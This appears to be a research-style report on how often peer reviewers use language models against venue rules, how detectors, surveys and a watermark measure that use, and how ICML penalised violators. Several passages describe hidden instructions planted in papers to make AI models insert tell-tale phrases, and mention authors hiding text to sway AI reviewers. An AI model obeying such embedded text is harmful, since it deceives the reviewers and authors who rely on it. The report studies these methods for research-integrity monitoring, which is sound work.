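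The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) also forbids reviewers to use generative AI, but it ran a detector instead of relying on their answers. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that the detector found AI-generated text in 348 of 7,211 reviewer comments from 2024, or 4.8%. False positives can explain little of this, because the detector flagged only 4 of 12,908 comments from before ChatGPT. But the detector could not distinguish a review written by a model from one that a model had translated or edited.

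The comparison is rough because the journals are different. If reviewers used models equally often at both publishers, fewer than one in five JAMA journal reviewers whose reviews contained detectable model text would have declared it. The proportion would be even lower if it included reviewers who used a model only to understand the paper, which leaves no text to detect.

Comparisons of declared and detected AI use in the same papers suggest that most authors who use AI don't disclose it. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) excerpts a *Nature* report that fewer than 25% of authors at the AACR journals disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required it. *Fear of stigma blamed* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a Peking University study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which only 76 disclosed the use of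 AI writing tools. Among the papers that the researchers suspected were written with such tools, only one in 40 disclosed it. Reviewers under a ban have even less reason to be frank, because they would be admitting to a breach, while authors can often declare AI use without admitting to one.

### What ICML's reviewers admitted anonymously

The survey by Kim and colleagues is the most detailed account so far of what reviewers do under a known rule. ICML's program chairs sent it to all reviewers, area chairs and senior area chairs, except those the conference had already caught using a model against the rules. The survey was anonymous, voluntary and unpaid, and ran from 5 to 19 July 2026. It received 1,486 valid responses, including 1,311 from reviewers and 160 from area chairs.

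Half of the reviewers (662) had used a model at some point. Of the 732 who said they were under the conservative policy, 165 (22.5%) had used one. Of the 425 reviewers under the permissive policy, 91.5% had used a model, and 155 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade.

Among all reviewers who used a model, 37.5% used it to check related work, the third most common purpose after polishing text and understanding the paper. The permissive policy allowed all three uses. The table shows what else reviewers under that policy reported.

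| Use of a model | Share reporting it | Status under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Not addressed |
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | 24.2% | Forbidden |
| Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | Not addressed |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | Forbidden |
| Understanding, evaluating or answering the authors' reply | 15.3% | Not addressed |
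| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Forbidden |
| Drawing together the other reviewers' opinions | 4.5% | Not addressed |

The 36.5% depends on which uses the researchers counted as forbidden. ICML forbade reviewers from using a model to assess a paper's quality, and asking one whether a proof is correct is arguably doing that. If such checks counted as forbidden, the share of rule-breakers would be at least 40.7%. On the other hand, someone who asked a model for edge cases to test their own objection may not have thought they were handing over judgement.

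The survey also asked reviewers whether any of their use might have been inappropriate, and 527 answered in their own words. Those who acknowledged inappropriate or borderline use often blamed the number of papers they had to review, a lack of time, or uncertainty about the rules. One reviewer thought a model may sometimes have influenced them "to change the final judgment". Others no longer felt the review was entirely their own.

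Many reviewers avoided language models in order to follow the policy. Of the 609 non-users who explained their choice, 61.7% mentioned compliance with the policy, 22.2% a wish to keep their judgement independent, and 21.5% distrust of models. Area chairs had received no specific guidance about models, and 46.9% reported using one, mostly to polish their writing or summarise the reviewers' opinions.

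Even when reviewers answer frankly, it may be unclear whether they complied. Almost all the users named their tools. ChatGPT made up 53.1% of mentions, Claude 22.6% and Gemini 15.3%. But Kim and colleagues could not tell from the tool names and subscription types whether a reviewer had met ICML's privacy requirements, which depend partly on account settings.

### Broader surveys

In a 2025 survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, more than half said they had used AI for peer review, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). The share was 77% in China and 65% in Africa, compared with 46% in Europe and 31% in North America. Research Information's *Most peer reviewers now use AI* notes that many used it to draft reports or summarise findings.

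The two summaries of the Frontiers survey give different figures for early-career researchers. NISO reports that 61% use AI in peer review, while Research Information gives 87% "adoption", which may refer to AI use in general. Both figures include any use, disclosed or not, so a researcher who once polished a review with AI for a journal that allows it counts the same as one who had a chatbot write a review for a journal that forbids it.

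*AI and peer review 2025*, a survey report by the physics publisher IOP Publishing, found that more than a third of respondents admitted using generative AI to write or improve review reports. Some had uploaded a full article and asked the tool to write the report, and some had used AI to clarify unfamiliar topics or check references. Many publishers forbid such uses, but because respondents review for different journals, the survey cannot show how many broke a rule.

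### How far to trust the answers

Only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey. They chose to take part, so the 22.5% could be off by more than the margin of error for a random sample, which would be about three percentage points. Reviewers who received ICML's Gold award for good work were a quarter of all reviewers but 41% of respondents. When Kim and colleagues reweighted to correct for this, the share of rule-breakers hardly changed, at 23.3% under the conservative policy and 35.9% under the permissive one. Reweighting by award cannot correct for other differences, such as any reluctance among rule-breakers to open a survey from the organisers, who had just rejected 497 papers.

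Leaving out the reviewers ICML had caught also lowers the estimate, since all of them had used a model under the conservative policy. But they were only 1% to 2% of all reviewers, so including them would raise the 22.5% by at most a few percentage points.

Memory is a bigger problem. Reviewers wrote their reviews in February and March. By July, 124 of them were unsure which policy they had been under, and another 30 did not answer that question. Kim and colleagues suggest that some had forgotten and others did not want to say. By subtraction, about 108 of these 154 people (70%) had used a model, and the 22.5% figure excludes all of them.

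ICML had placed 63% of its reviewers under the conservative policy. If the same was true of the respondents, about 826 of them were under it, 94 more than the number who said they were. Those 94 would have to come from the uncertain group, in which only 46 people had not used a model, so at least 48 of them must have used one. Between 26% and 31% of the respondents under the conservative policy would then have broken the rule.

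Respondents also had to decide what counted as use. The survey asked whether they had used a language model "at any point" in the review process. A scrupulous reviewer might have answered "yes" because of inadvertent use, which the conservative policy excused, while another might have answered "no" after asking a chatbot about a single unfamiliar term. The question covered all of a reviewer's papers together, so the 22.5% is a share of reviewers, and the share of reviews could be much smaller.

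Finally, reviewers may lie even in an anonymous survey. If $t$ is the true share of reviewers who used a model and $a$ is the proportion of those users who admit it, the reported share will be $r = ta$. If a third of the users under the conservative policy denied it, the true share would be $0.225 / 0.667$, or about 34%. Reviewers may also overstate how careful they were. Of those who used a model, 83.7% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully, but the researchers could not verify this.

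### Do penalties teach reviewers to conceal?

Whether a penalty encourages honesty depends on what it punishes. Suppose a reviewer has already used a model and cares only about their own interests. If declaring it costs them $c$, and a venue catches undeclared use with probability $p$ and imposes a penalty $F$, they will declare it only if

$$c < pF.$$

Under an enforced no-use rule, reviewers who declare use are certain to be penalized, so $c$ is at least as large as $F$ and silence is always the better choice for them. A disclosure rule reduces $c$ to the paperwork, the embarrassment and any loss of credit. A heavy penalty for undeclared use can then make reviewers declare it, but only if the venue catches enough of those who don't. If it catches one in 50, the penalty must be more than 50 times as bad as declaring.

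Most reviewers aren't this calculating, as the many who obeyed ICML's ban show. The AACR's experience suggests that a ban alone may have only a short-lived effect. Evanko and Di Natale report that detections in reviewer comments fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter when the journals introduced their ban, then started rising again. They describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but the counts give about 26%. The figures also don't show whether detections fell because reviewers stopped using models or because they got better at hiding it.

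Employees in other workplaces often hide their AI use. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, and more than half reported hiding their use and presenting AI output as their own. Some of ICML's respondents concluded that unenforceable restrictions mainly "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". They preferred to allow broad use and judge the quality of the review. Others thought the difficulty of enforcement justified a complete ban, because any permitted use would gradually expand.

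### Declaring how much, not just whether

A yes-or-no question forces a reviewer who corrected a few sentences to give the same answer as one who delegated the whole review. Kim and colleagues propose an "LLM usage form" on which reviewers would describe what they did, for example that they used several prompts to check whether a particular theorem was correct. They also want conferences to make clear that such a declaration carries no stigma. These declarations would help organisers better understand how reviewers work and perhaps which rules they find unclear.

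A form could instead offer fixed grades. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), an experiment on how AI reviewers respond to authors' declarations, uses a six-level scale. The first four levels are no AI, help with writing, help with code, and help with research design and analysis. At the fifth, an AI agent runs the experiments and drafts the text while the authors check each step. At the sixth, AI does everything. A scale for reviewers could follow the tasks in ICML's survey, from polishing through checking and drafting to judging the paper.

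Graded disclosure options make an honest answer less damaging for reviewers who only polished their text, but they also make it easy to lie. A reviewer who had a model write everything can tick "polishing", and the organisers would struggle to disprove it because detectors often cannot tell a heavily polished review from a generated one. ICLR demands the original text so that organisers can check such claims, but this makes more work for honest reviewers.

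Authors face a similar problem. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* argues that publishers' policies specify what authors must disclose but mostly don't address what happens after a reviewer reads the disclosure. Unless a venue limits how others may use a disclosure, the people making it have to guess how much it will hurt them.

### PREreview's attempt at a rule without punishment

PREreview is a website that publishes open reviews of preprints, which are papers that authors post before a journal has accepted them. Its staff had noticed reviews that seemed AI-written but had no declaration of AI use, and reviewers who declared their use properly but published many reviews very quickly. *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* (Sansing, 2026) sets out the expanded policy of October 2026, which aims to make AI use visible "without being punitive".

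PREreview requires reviewers to declare AI use if a model helped to generate ideas or organise the whole review. They need not declare that they occasionally used AI to polish a few sentences, because PREreview does not want readers to think less of people who write in a second language. A declared review carries the label "AI-supported review" near the top, and the reviewer gives up copyright in it. PREreview also does not add it to the reviewer's ORCID record, the public list of a researcher's work. Failure to declare violates the code of conduct, and staff will investigate violations. They may become suspicious if, for example, someone publishes several long reviews with the same structure within a short time.

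These consequences still penalise disclosure for a reviewer who wants credit. A reviewer who declares that a model helped to organise their review loses the ORCID entry, but would have kept it by staying quiet unless the staff found out. PREreview has this rule because it doesn't think it can accurately credit a person as the author of text that a model generated. But the rule still gives reviewers an incentive to stay silent, though a weaker one than the threat of losing a paper.

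The policy is also less clear about language help than its stated aim suggests. Sansing's list of what reviewers must declare includes using AI to clean up or translate the language "across all of your reviews." The reviewers most likely to need this help are the second-language writers the exemption was supposed to protect. PREreview invites them to write in a language they are comfortable with instead, which avoids the label but may leave them with fewer readers.

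## How much undisclosed use is there, and how much is caught?

Reviewers declare model use so rarely that counting declarations gives almost no idea of how common it is. Researchers instead estimate it from the reviews. They can estimate how many reviews across a whole conference involved a model even if they cannot tell whether any particular one did, because the estimate only has to be accurate for the conference as a whole.

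### Estimating a share from word frequencies

After ChatGPT's release, some adjectives suddenly became much more common in reviews. At ICLR 2024, a review sentence was 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable" as in earlier years, and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous". Liang, Izzo and colleagues used such shifts in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) to estimate how much of the review text at four AI conferences came from a language model.

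They treat all the sentences in a set of reviews as a mixture from two sources. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that a person writes the sentence $x$, $Q(x)$ the probability that a model writes it, and $\alpha$ the unknown share of sentences that come from a model. The probability of finding $x$ in the reviews is then

$$(1-\alpha)P(x) + \alpha Q(x).$$

For $n$ sentences, the best estimate is the $\alpha$ that makes the whole collection most probable, which means the one that maximises

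$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha Q(x_i)\big].$$

To calculate $P$ and $Q$, Liang and colleagues look only at which adjectives a sentence contains. They take the share of human sentences with each adjective, $p(t)$, from ICLR reviews of 2018 to 2022. The share for models comes from reviews that they had a model write of past papers, following the conference's own instructions. If adjectives occur independently of one another, the probability of a human sentence is

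$$P(x) = \prod_{t \in x} p(t) \prod_{t \notin x} \big(1 - p(t)\big),$$

and $Q(x)$ has the same form. Independence is only approximately true, but it reduces the whole method to counting words.

A made-up example with a single adjective shows how this works. Suppose the adjective appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of model sentences, and a conference's reviews contain it in 1,600 of 100,000 sentences. The log-likelihood is

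$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha) = 1{,}600 \ln(0.01 + 0.1\alpha) + 98{,}400 \ln(0.99 - 0.1\alpha).$$

The likelihood is highest when the predicted share of sentences with the adjective, $0.01 + 0.1\alpha$, equals the observed 1.6%, so $\alpha = 0.06$. Models therefore wrote about 6,000 of the 100,000 sentences. Of the 1,600 sentences that contain the adjective, models wrote 660 and people wrote 940. Nobody can tell which are which, so the estimate is useful for describing the conference but not for accusing a reviewer.

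The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human reviews from ICLR 2023, written before ChatGPT's release, and a known share of model-written reviews, up to 25%. Its estimates of that share were off by less than 1.8 percentage points. When the researchers ran conventional detectors and counted the reviews each one flagged, even the best detector was off by up to 6.2 points.

"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that models had written or substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023, 6.5% for the robotics conference CoRL 2023 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023. For the previous year's reviews, written before ChatGPT was released, the method gave 1.6% for ICLR, 1.9% for NeurIPS and 2.4% for CoRL, so the true shares were probably a point or two lower than estimated. Reviews for 15 *Nature* group journals showed no significant increase.

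These figures are shares of text, so they don't measure how many reviewers used a model. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only the typos and grammar in human reviews, the estimate hardly rose. When they had it expand a reviewer's outline into full prose, the method counted nearly all of the text as model-written. An estimate of 10.6% could mean that about a tenth of reviewers had a model write their whole review, or that more of them had a model write up their own notes for part of it.

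The estimates were higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, for reviewers who reported low confidence, and for those who replied less to the authors. This fits the explanation that overworked reviewers turn to models to save time, though the researchers stress that they cannot show causation. The figures cover only the first review cycles after ChatGPT's release, and the word counts would need updating for newer models.

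### Counting review by review

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) classified all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024 with GPTZero. They counted a review as model-assisted if GPTZero gave it less than a 50% probability of being human-written. To correct for false positives, they ran the same test on reviews from before ChatGPT and subtracted the average share it flagged.

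Their estimate that 15.8% of reviews (4,428) were model-assisted is a lower bound. If $\pi$ is the true share of model-assisted reviews, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the detector flags a share of $\pi d + (1-\pi)f$. Subtracting $f$ leaves $\pi(d-f)$, which is less than $\pi$ because no detector catches everything. The bound holds only if the false positive rate stayed the same. If people had begun to write more like ChatGPT by 2024, the researchers subtracted too little. GPTZero flagged at least one review for 49.4% of the submissions.

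This result is compatible with the estimate by Liang and colleagues for the same conference. If 15.8% of reviews were model-assisted and of average length, models would have had to write about two thirds of the sentences in those reviews to account for 10.6% of all the text. But when Demetrio and colleagues ran Binoculars on the same reviews with a very strict threshold, it flagged only 217, about a twentieth as many as GPTZero. The number of flagged reviews is a poor guide to how many were model-assisted unless the detector's detection rate is known.

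### The dispute over ICLR 2026

The most widely quoted figure comes from Pangram, which sells a detector. The company ran EditLens on all ICLR 2026 reviews in November 2025, after the researcher Graham Neubig offered a bounty for such an analysis. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half.

Few of these reviews are likely to have been written without a model. As a control, Pangram ran the same program on ICLR's reviews from 2022. The program labelled about one in 1,000 of them lightly edited, one in 5,000 moderately edited and one in 10,000 heavily edited, but none fully generated.

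Saha and colleagues warn that the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement, because detectors often label reviews that a person and a model wrote together as fully generated. If 40% of ICLR's reviews were written by people and polished by a model, the error rates in their tests imply that these reviews would add only 1.2 percentage points to the total with careful prompting, but about eight points without it. Nearly all reviews that a model expanded from a person's main points would count toward the total.

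The 21% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many reviews consist mostly of a model's prose, but it may be far too high for how many reviewers let a model judge the paper. The comparison by Duarte and colleagues also suggests this. Their claim-based detector labelled only 5% of a sample of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully generated, while EditLens labelled 24%.

Pangram's count also seems to miss some clearly model-written reviews, according to the blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. The post also collects examples that authors shared publicly. One reviewer complained about "too much empty space" in a paper, probably because the model could not read the figures. Another pasted in a model's answer, including its introductory remarks.

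A generated review broke ICLR's rule only if the reviewer did not disclose the model's use, so even a perfect count of generated reviews would not give the number of violations. The share of undisclosed use could be below 21% if many reviewers declared it, or above 50% if hardly any did. ICLR's stricter disclosure rule for 2027 should make this share easier to determine.

### Cancer journals before and after a ban

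The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) is a clearer case because in late 2023 its journals banned reviewers from using generative AI. Evanko and Di Natale used Pangram's detector to examine 29,544 reviewer comments submitted to ten AACR journals from 2021 to 2024. Quarterly detections fell from 46 to 34 when the ban began. Their totals imply roughly 1,900 comments per quarter around that time, so the share of comments flagged fell from about 2.4% to 1.8%.

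With counts this small, chance could produce such a difference. But detections had been climbing since early 2023 and might have kept rising without the ban. Either way, the detector flagged an average of 87 comments per quarter in 2024, almost twice as many as just before the ban. Nearly all of these were apparent violations of the ban, and a detector that misses most polished text would have overlooked many more.

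### Three measures of the same ban

At ICML 2026, researchers measured compliance with one rule against language model use in three ways and got widely different results. Practically all use that broke the rule was undisclosed, since reviewers had affirmed their compliance.

| | Watermark | Anonymous survey | Pangram sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1.5% flagged | 22.5% admitted use | 47.8% not classed as human-written |
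| Unit | Reviews | Reviewers | Reviews |
| Number examined | About 53,000 | 732 | 400, weighted to represent all reviews |
| What counts | Both planted phrases appear in the review | Any use during the review process | Some or all of the wording resembles a model's |
| Main errors | Misses nearly everything except copied output | Depends on who answers, memory and honesty | Misses most polishing and may flag permitted tools |

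Some of the difference comes from counting reviews in one case and reviewers in the other. ICML placed 63% of its 17,310 main-track reviewers under the ban, or about 10,900 people, who wrote just under five reviews each. According to Agarwal and colleagues, 506 of them wrote the 795 flagged reviews. So 1.5% of the reviews were flagged, but 4.6% of the reviewers had at least one review flagged. That is still only a fifth of the share who admitted use in the survey.

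The watermark also detects mainly copied output, whereas the survey covered any use. Even the reviewers who were caught seem to have escaped detection some of the time. Most of the models that ICML tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, so a reviewer who pasted in a model's answer for all five papers would have about four reviews flagged on average. The 506 reviewers who were caught averaged 1.6 flagged reviews, and only 51 of them had more than half of their reviews flagged. The others must have used a model for only some of their reviews, reworded its output, or used a chatbot that didn't follow the instruction.

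The Pangram result is harder to explain. Kim and colleagues drew 100 reviews from each of eight combinations of paper and reviewer policy, and weighted the results to represent the whole conference. On papers under the conservative policy, Pangram classed 52.2% of the reviews as human-written (95% confidence interval 45.9% to 58.4%) and the other 47.8% as AI-generated or mixed. That is about twice the survey's figure, but it should be lower, because a detector misses uses that leave no trace in the text.

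Permitted tools can explain some of this, since Pangram labelled 11% of Grammarly-corrected reviews "Mixed" in the tests by Saha and colleagues. Suppose that all the reviewers who obeyed the ban accepted every Grammarly suggestion, as in those tests. If $v$ is the share of reviews that broke the ban and Pangram recognised all of them, then

$$v + 0.11(1-v) = 0.478,$$

which gives $v \approx 0.41$. So even under a very generous assumption about grammar checkers, about four in ten reviews would have broken the rule. The true share would be higher still, since Pangram misses most polished reviews.

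There is some reason to doubt the detector, however. Pangram classed only 59.0% of reviews as human-written even among reviewers who had asked for the ban and received it. It would be surprising if four in ten reviews by people who preferred to work without models broke the rule. Some may have chosen the ban only because they wanted it for their own papers. But Pangram may also wrongly flag a larger share of reviews today than it did in tests on reviews from before ChatGPT, for example because people now translate their reviews with software or have picked up models' writing habits.

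It is easier to see why the survey's figure would be too low, since violators may have skipped the survey or denied using a language model. The true share of reviewers who broke the ban is probably well above 22.5%, though the Pangram sample is too uncertain to show by how much.

### How much did the ban change?

Among reviewers willing to work under either policy, ICML randomly assigned some to the conservative policy, which banned model use, or the permissive one. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each group. It detected model text in 64.6% of reviews under the permissive policy and 51.8% under the conservative one. Because the assignment was random, the difference of about 13 percentage points is good evidence that the ban reduced model use. The difference also makes it unlikely that Pangram's labels are mostly noise. But the ban reduced the share of reviews with detectable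 model text by only a fifth.

The survey suggests a much larger effect, since 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used a model, compared with 22.5% under the conservative policy, which banned it. But the survey did not compare randomised groups, and reviewers who disliked models were more likely to be under the ban. More importantly, only reviewers under the ban had a reason to deny using a model. If the detector is even roughly right, some of those who denied it had used one.

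The watermark flagged around 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, almost twice the share under the ban. ICML took no action on these because uses that the policy allowed can also produce a match. Caution may partly explain the lower rate under the ban, since the watermark was public knowledge for most of the review period and only reviewers under the ban had reason to worry about it.

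The 2.9%, or about 990 reviews, is more useful as a test of the watermark itself. If the reviewers who wrote them averaged 1.6 flagged reviews each, as under the ban, there were about 630 such reviewers, or 10% of the 6,400 under the permissive policy. Since 91.5% of reviewers under that policy reported using a model and had little reason to hide it, the watermark flagged only about one in nine users.

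### What share of violators did ICML catch?

The survey left out reviewers whom ICML had already caught, so its 22.5% describes the people who escaped. Applied to the roughly 10,400 other reviewers under the ban, it gives about 2,340 undetected violators. Adding the 506 whom ICML caught brings the total to about 2,850, so the share caught is

$$\frac{506}{506 + 0.225 \times 10{,}400} \approx 18\%.$$

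Sampling error in the survey alone puts the 18% estimate anywhere between 16% and 20%. The other assumptions matter more, and most of them make the estimate too high.

| Assumption | How it may fail | Effect on the share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents used models as often as other uncaught reviewers | Violators may have avoided the survey | Lower |
| Respondents told the truth | Some violators may have denied it | 13% if a third of them did |
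| Leaving out people who were unsure of their policy makes no difference | About 70% of this group had used a model | 14% to 16% if some of them were under the ban |
| Everyone who said "yes" had broken the ban | Some may have meant excused tools | 30% if half of them had not broken it |
| The survey left out all 506 caught reviewers | The researchers put the excluded group at 1% to 2% of all reviewers, but 506 is nearly 3% | Slightly higher |
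| All 506 caught reviewers had used a model | The chance of even one false match is about one in 10,000 | Practically none |

The other two measures suggest a lower share. If 47.8% of reviews under the ban contain model text, as Pangram's results indicate, and reviewers had similar workloads, then at least 47.8% of reviewers used a model at least once. That would be about 5,200 people, of whom ICML caught at most 10%. Under the permissive policy, the watermark flagged one in nine users. If it flagged the same share under the ban, there were about 4,700 violators and ICML caught 11% of them. This assumes that reviewers used models in the same way under both policies. Those who broke the ban may have been more careful to remove traces, in which case ICML caught an even smaller share.

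ICML probably caught between a tenth and a fifth of the reviewers who broke its ban. It caught a smaller share of the reviews that broke the ban, because one match is enough to catch a reviewer who used a model several times. If 47.8% of the 53,000 reviews contained model text, the watermark flagged 3% of those roughly 25,000 reviews.

These estimates leave out reviewers who broke the permissive policy. Of the survey respondents under that policy, 36.5% reported a forbidden use. If that rate held for the whole group, about 2,300 reviewers broke the policy, roughly as many as the survey implies escaped detection under the ban. The watermark could not have identified them because it cannot distinguish forbidden uses from allowed ones.

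## What has happened to reviewers who were caught?

ICML 2026 caught 506 reviewers using language models in violation of its ban. It deleted at least one review by each of them, rejected papers tied to 398, and expelled 51 from the reviewer pool. The organisers could not tell from a match how much of a review a model had written, so the penalty depended on how many of a person's reviews matched and whether a submission had named that person as its reciprocal reviewer.

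### The ICML case from agreement to announcement

Before reviewing began, ICML published a policy that allowed the program chairs to reject the submissions of any reviewer who broke their assigned rule. Authors named their reciprocal reviewers when they submitted their papers in January. A team that began to doubt its nominee after ICML stopped accepting changes could not choose someone else.

Kim and colleagues' figures imply that about seven in ten of the reviewers under the ban had told ICML that either policy suited them, and about a quarter had preferred the ban. The rest were late recruits whom ICML placed under it. ICML had also reserved the right to place reviewers who preferred the permissive policy under the ban, but the chairs report that they did not do this to anyone with a strong preference.

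By the time reviewing opened on 12 February, the organisers had hidden an instruction in each paper, with two phrases drawn at random from a dictionary of 170,000. On 14 February, ICML added a note to its reviewer instructions. It still barred authors from hiding text to win a favourable review, but it would not penalise papers whose prompts "merely seek to detect the use of LLMs by reviewers". ICML did not mention that the organisers had planted such prompts themselves. The note partly protected authors whom a reviewer might blame for the hidden text, but attentive readers could also infer from it that somebody might be testing them.

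The scheme was public knowledge for about four weeks, almost the entire review period, so the reviewers ICML caught had time to hear of it. They either missed the news or used a model carelessly anyway. They also affirmed on each review form that they had complied.

Reviews were due on 12 March. The organisers searched them for the planted phrases and had a person check every match. Within two weeks of the deadline, they announced that they had found 795 reviews that broke the ban. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as about 1% of all reviews, including those under the permissive policy.

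### Who lost a review, a role or a paper

ICML deleted every flagged review. If it had flagged more than half of a reviewer's reviews, it deleted the others too and removed the person from the reviewer pool. This happened to 51 people, about a tenth of those caught. The other 455 stayed on as reviewers, and any of their unflagged reviews still counted towards decisions on papers.

This threshold was hardest on people with few papers to review. A reviewer assigned five papers had to submit three flagged reviews before ICML expelled them. Someone an area chair had recruited to review a single paper would have reached the threshold with one.

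The rejections followed a separate test. ICML rejected a paper if its designated reciprocal reviewer had written at least one flagged review. It could have gone further, because under ICML's ethics rules a reviewer who neglects their duties can lose every submission on which they are an author. The totals fit the narrower penalty. Nobody could be the reciprocal reviewer for more than two papers, so if $x$ reviewers lost one paper and $y$ lost two,

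$$x + y = 398, \qquad x + 2y = 497,$$

which gives 299 reviewers who lost one paper and 99 who lost two. An author with six submissions who was the nominee on only one of them would have lost that one and kept the other five.

The remaining 108 reviewers lost no papers, because they were not the reciprocal reviewers of any paper still under consideration. Some may have been volunteers without a submission. Others may have been authors, since ICML generally required anyone with four or more submissions to review, even if no paper named them as its reciprocal reviewer. Such an author could have broken the ban and kept all their papers. ICML could have rejected those papers too under its ethics rules, which explicitly extend this penalty beyond reciprocal reviewers.

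ICML's first announcement obscured this difference by attributing the 497 rejections to 506 reciprocal reviewers, which implied that everyone caught had lost a paper. On 26 March the organisers corrected the number of reciprocal reviewers to 398 and explained who the other 108 were, but the number of rejected papers stayed the same.

The 497 papers were about 2% of all submissions. ICML accepted 26.6% of submissions that year, so if these papers were of average quality, around 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted. The rest would probably have been rejected anyway, but their authors lost the chance to respond to reviewers.

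A violation may also affect a reviewer at other venues, because ICML collects the names of people who have breached its ethics standards and may give the list to conferences, journals or other organisations that request it for their own decisions. The public announcement of the penalties did not name anyone.

### Checking the published error rate

In the update of 26 March, the organisers also put the probability that their test had wrongly flagged even one review under the ban (the family-wise error rate) at one in 10,000. They did not show the calculation, but the size of the dictionary makes a rough check possible.

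An honest review that contains $m$ of the dictionary's phrases contains $m(m-1)/2$ of the 14.4 billion possible pairs, and any of these could by chance be the pair drawn for that paper. The published rate is the one we would expect if each of the roughly 53,000 reviews contained about eight of the phrases.

This is an illustration, and ICML may have calculated the rate differently. It assumes that every pair was equally likely to be drawn and that all reviews contained the same number of phrases. Several reviewers of one paper could share a pair, but that does not change the expected number of false matches. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how often the phrases occur in human writing, so eight might be too low. The next table shows how much that would matter.

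| Dictionary phrases in each honest review | Expected false matches in 53,000 reviews |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.0007 |
| 50 | 0.0045 |
| 100 | 0.018 |

Even with 100 phrases in every review, the chance of a single false match would be below 2%. The risk would be somewhat higher if some reviews contained more phrases than others, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of phrases. For example, if half the reviews contained 16 phrases and the other half none, the average would still be eight, but we would expect about twice as many false matches. Chance could not plausibly account for even a handful of the 795 matches in any of these cases.

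The rate covers only coincidental matches. It excludes mistakes such as checking a review against the wrong paper's phrases, and it cannot show who was using the reviewer's account. It also excludes reviewers who quoted the hidden text, and ICML gives no error rate for the manual check meant to clear them.

### Area chairs and papers left short of reviews

ICML asked area chairs to check that each paper had four reviewers, and required at least three good reviews per paper. The main track ended up with about 3.8 reviews per paper, so a typical paper that lost one was close to the minimum. The 795 deleted reviews affected at most about 3% of papers, but when a paper fell below three reviews, its area chair had to find a replacement quickly. The emergency reviewing period ran from 13 to 23 March, and authors were to begin answering their reviews on the 24th. Area chairs could ask reviewers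 with spare capacity, invite somebody new or, as a last resort, write the missing review themselves.

The rejections also wasted honest work. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews. If the 497 papers had the average number of reviews, reviewers had written about 1,900 for them, more than twice as many as ICML deleted for breaking the ban.

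The organisers also warned that reviewers who had lost their own papers might stop responding. ICML had flagged these 398 people for about 1.6 reviews per person. If their workload was typical, each had written just under five, so well over 1,000 of their reviews were still in use as the discussion with authors was starting. The chairs contacted the affected area chairs and senior area chairs to offer support, but did not report how many reviewers stopped responding.

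*ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (Mao, 2026) describes the case from an area chair's perspective. Mao handled 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and ICML rejected one of them because of its reviewer's violation. With 2% of papers rejected, more than a quarter of area chairs with that many papers would have lost at least one. Mao found it confusing that reviewers knew which policy applied to them while area chairs did not.

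ICML hid the policies from area chairs and told them to treat all reviews alike. This caused difficulty once people knew about the planted phrases. Some authors and area chairs reported reviews that looked model-written, but some of those reviews may have contained the phrases because of uses that the permissive policy allowed. ICML told area chairs not to disregard a review because of the phrases alone. They could give it less weight if it was poor, or if the authors had rebutted it and the reviewer had not adequately replied. They were to report stronger signs of a wholly delegated review, such as invented citations, to the program chairs.

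ICML's instructions to area chairs rule out generative AI "in any form", although Kim and colleagues write that area chairs had no specific guidance about models. Nearly half of the area chairs who answered the later survey said they had used a model anyway. ICML's ethics rules let it reject the papers of area chairs who neglect their duties, but the penalties announced in March covered only reviewers.

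### Could a reviewer appeal?

ICML's ethics rules, its policy on language models and its announcement of the penalties do not describe how a reviewer or co-author can contest the result of an investigation. Under the ethics rules, the program chairs, the integrity chair or an oversight committee investigate suspected misconduct.

In the update of 26 March, the chairs thanked those who had written to acknowledge the violation and accept responsibility. They did not say how many had disputed the finding or whether they had reinstated any papers. In September, Kim and colleagues still gave the number of rejections as 497, so any successful appeals were either very few or not reflected in that total.

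A reviewer who wanted to contest the finding would have had few arguments. Using the model only for polishing, or only to understand a proof, was no defence because the ban covered both. A claim of coincidence would have failed given the numbers above. The reviewer could still have argued that the organisers had made a clerical mistake, that the review was quoting the hidden text, or that a permitted tool had somehow read the manuscript and altered the review.

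Co-authors were in an even weaker position to challenge a rejection. The evidence was in a review of somebody else's paper, and ICML's rules treated submissions and reviews as confidential, so the reviewer was not allowed to show the flagged text to their co-authors without the program chairs' approval. The co-authors would have had to rely on the reviewer's word or on the organisers.

### What other venues punish

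ICML punished reviewers for breaking an agreement and said explicitly that it was not judging the quality of their reviews. ICLR focused on quality when it responded to complaints in November 2025. It threatened reviewers over false claims and invented references, whether or not they had used a model.

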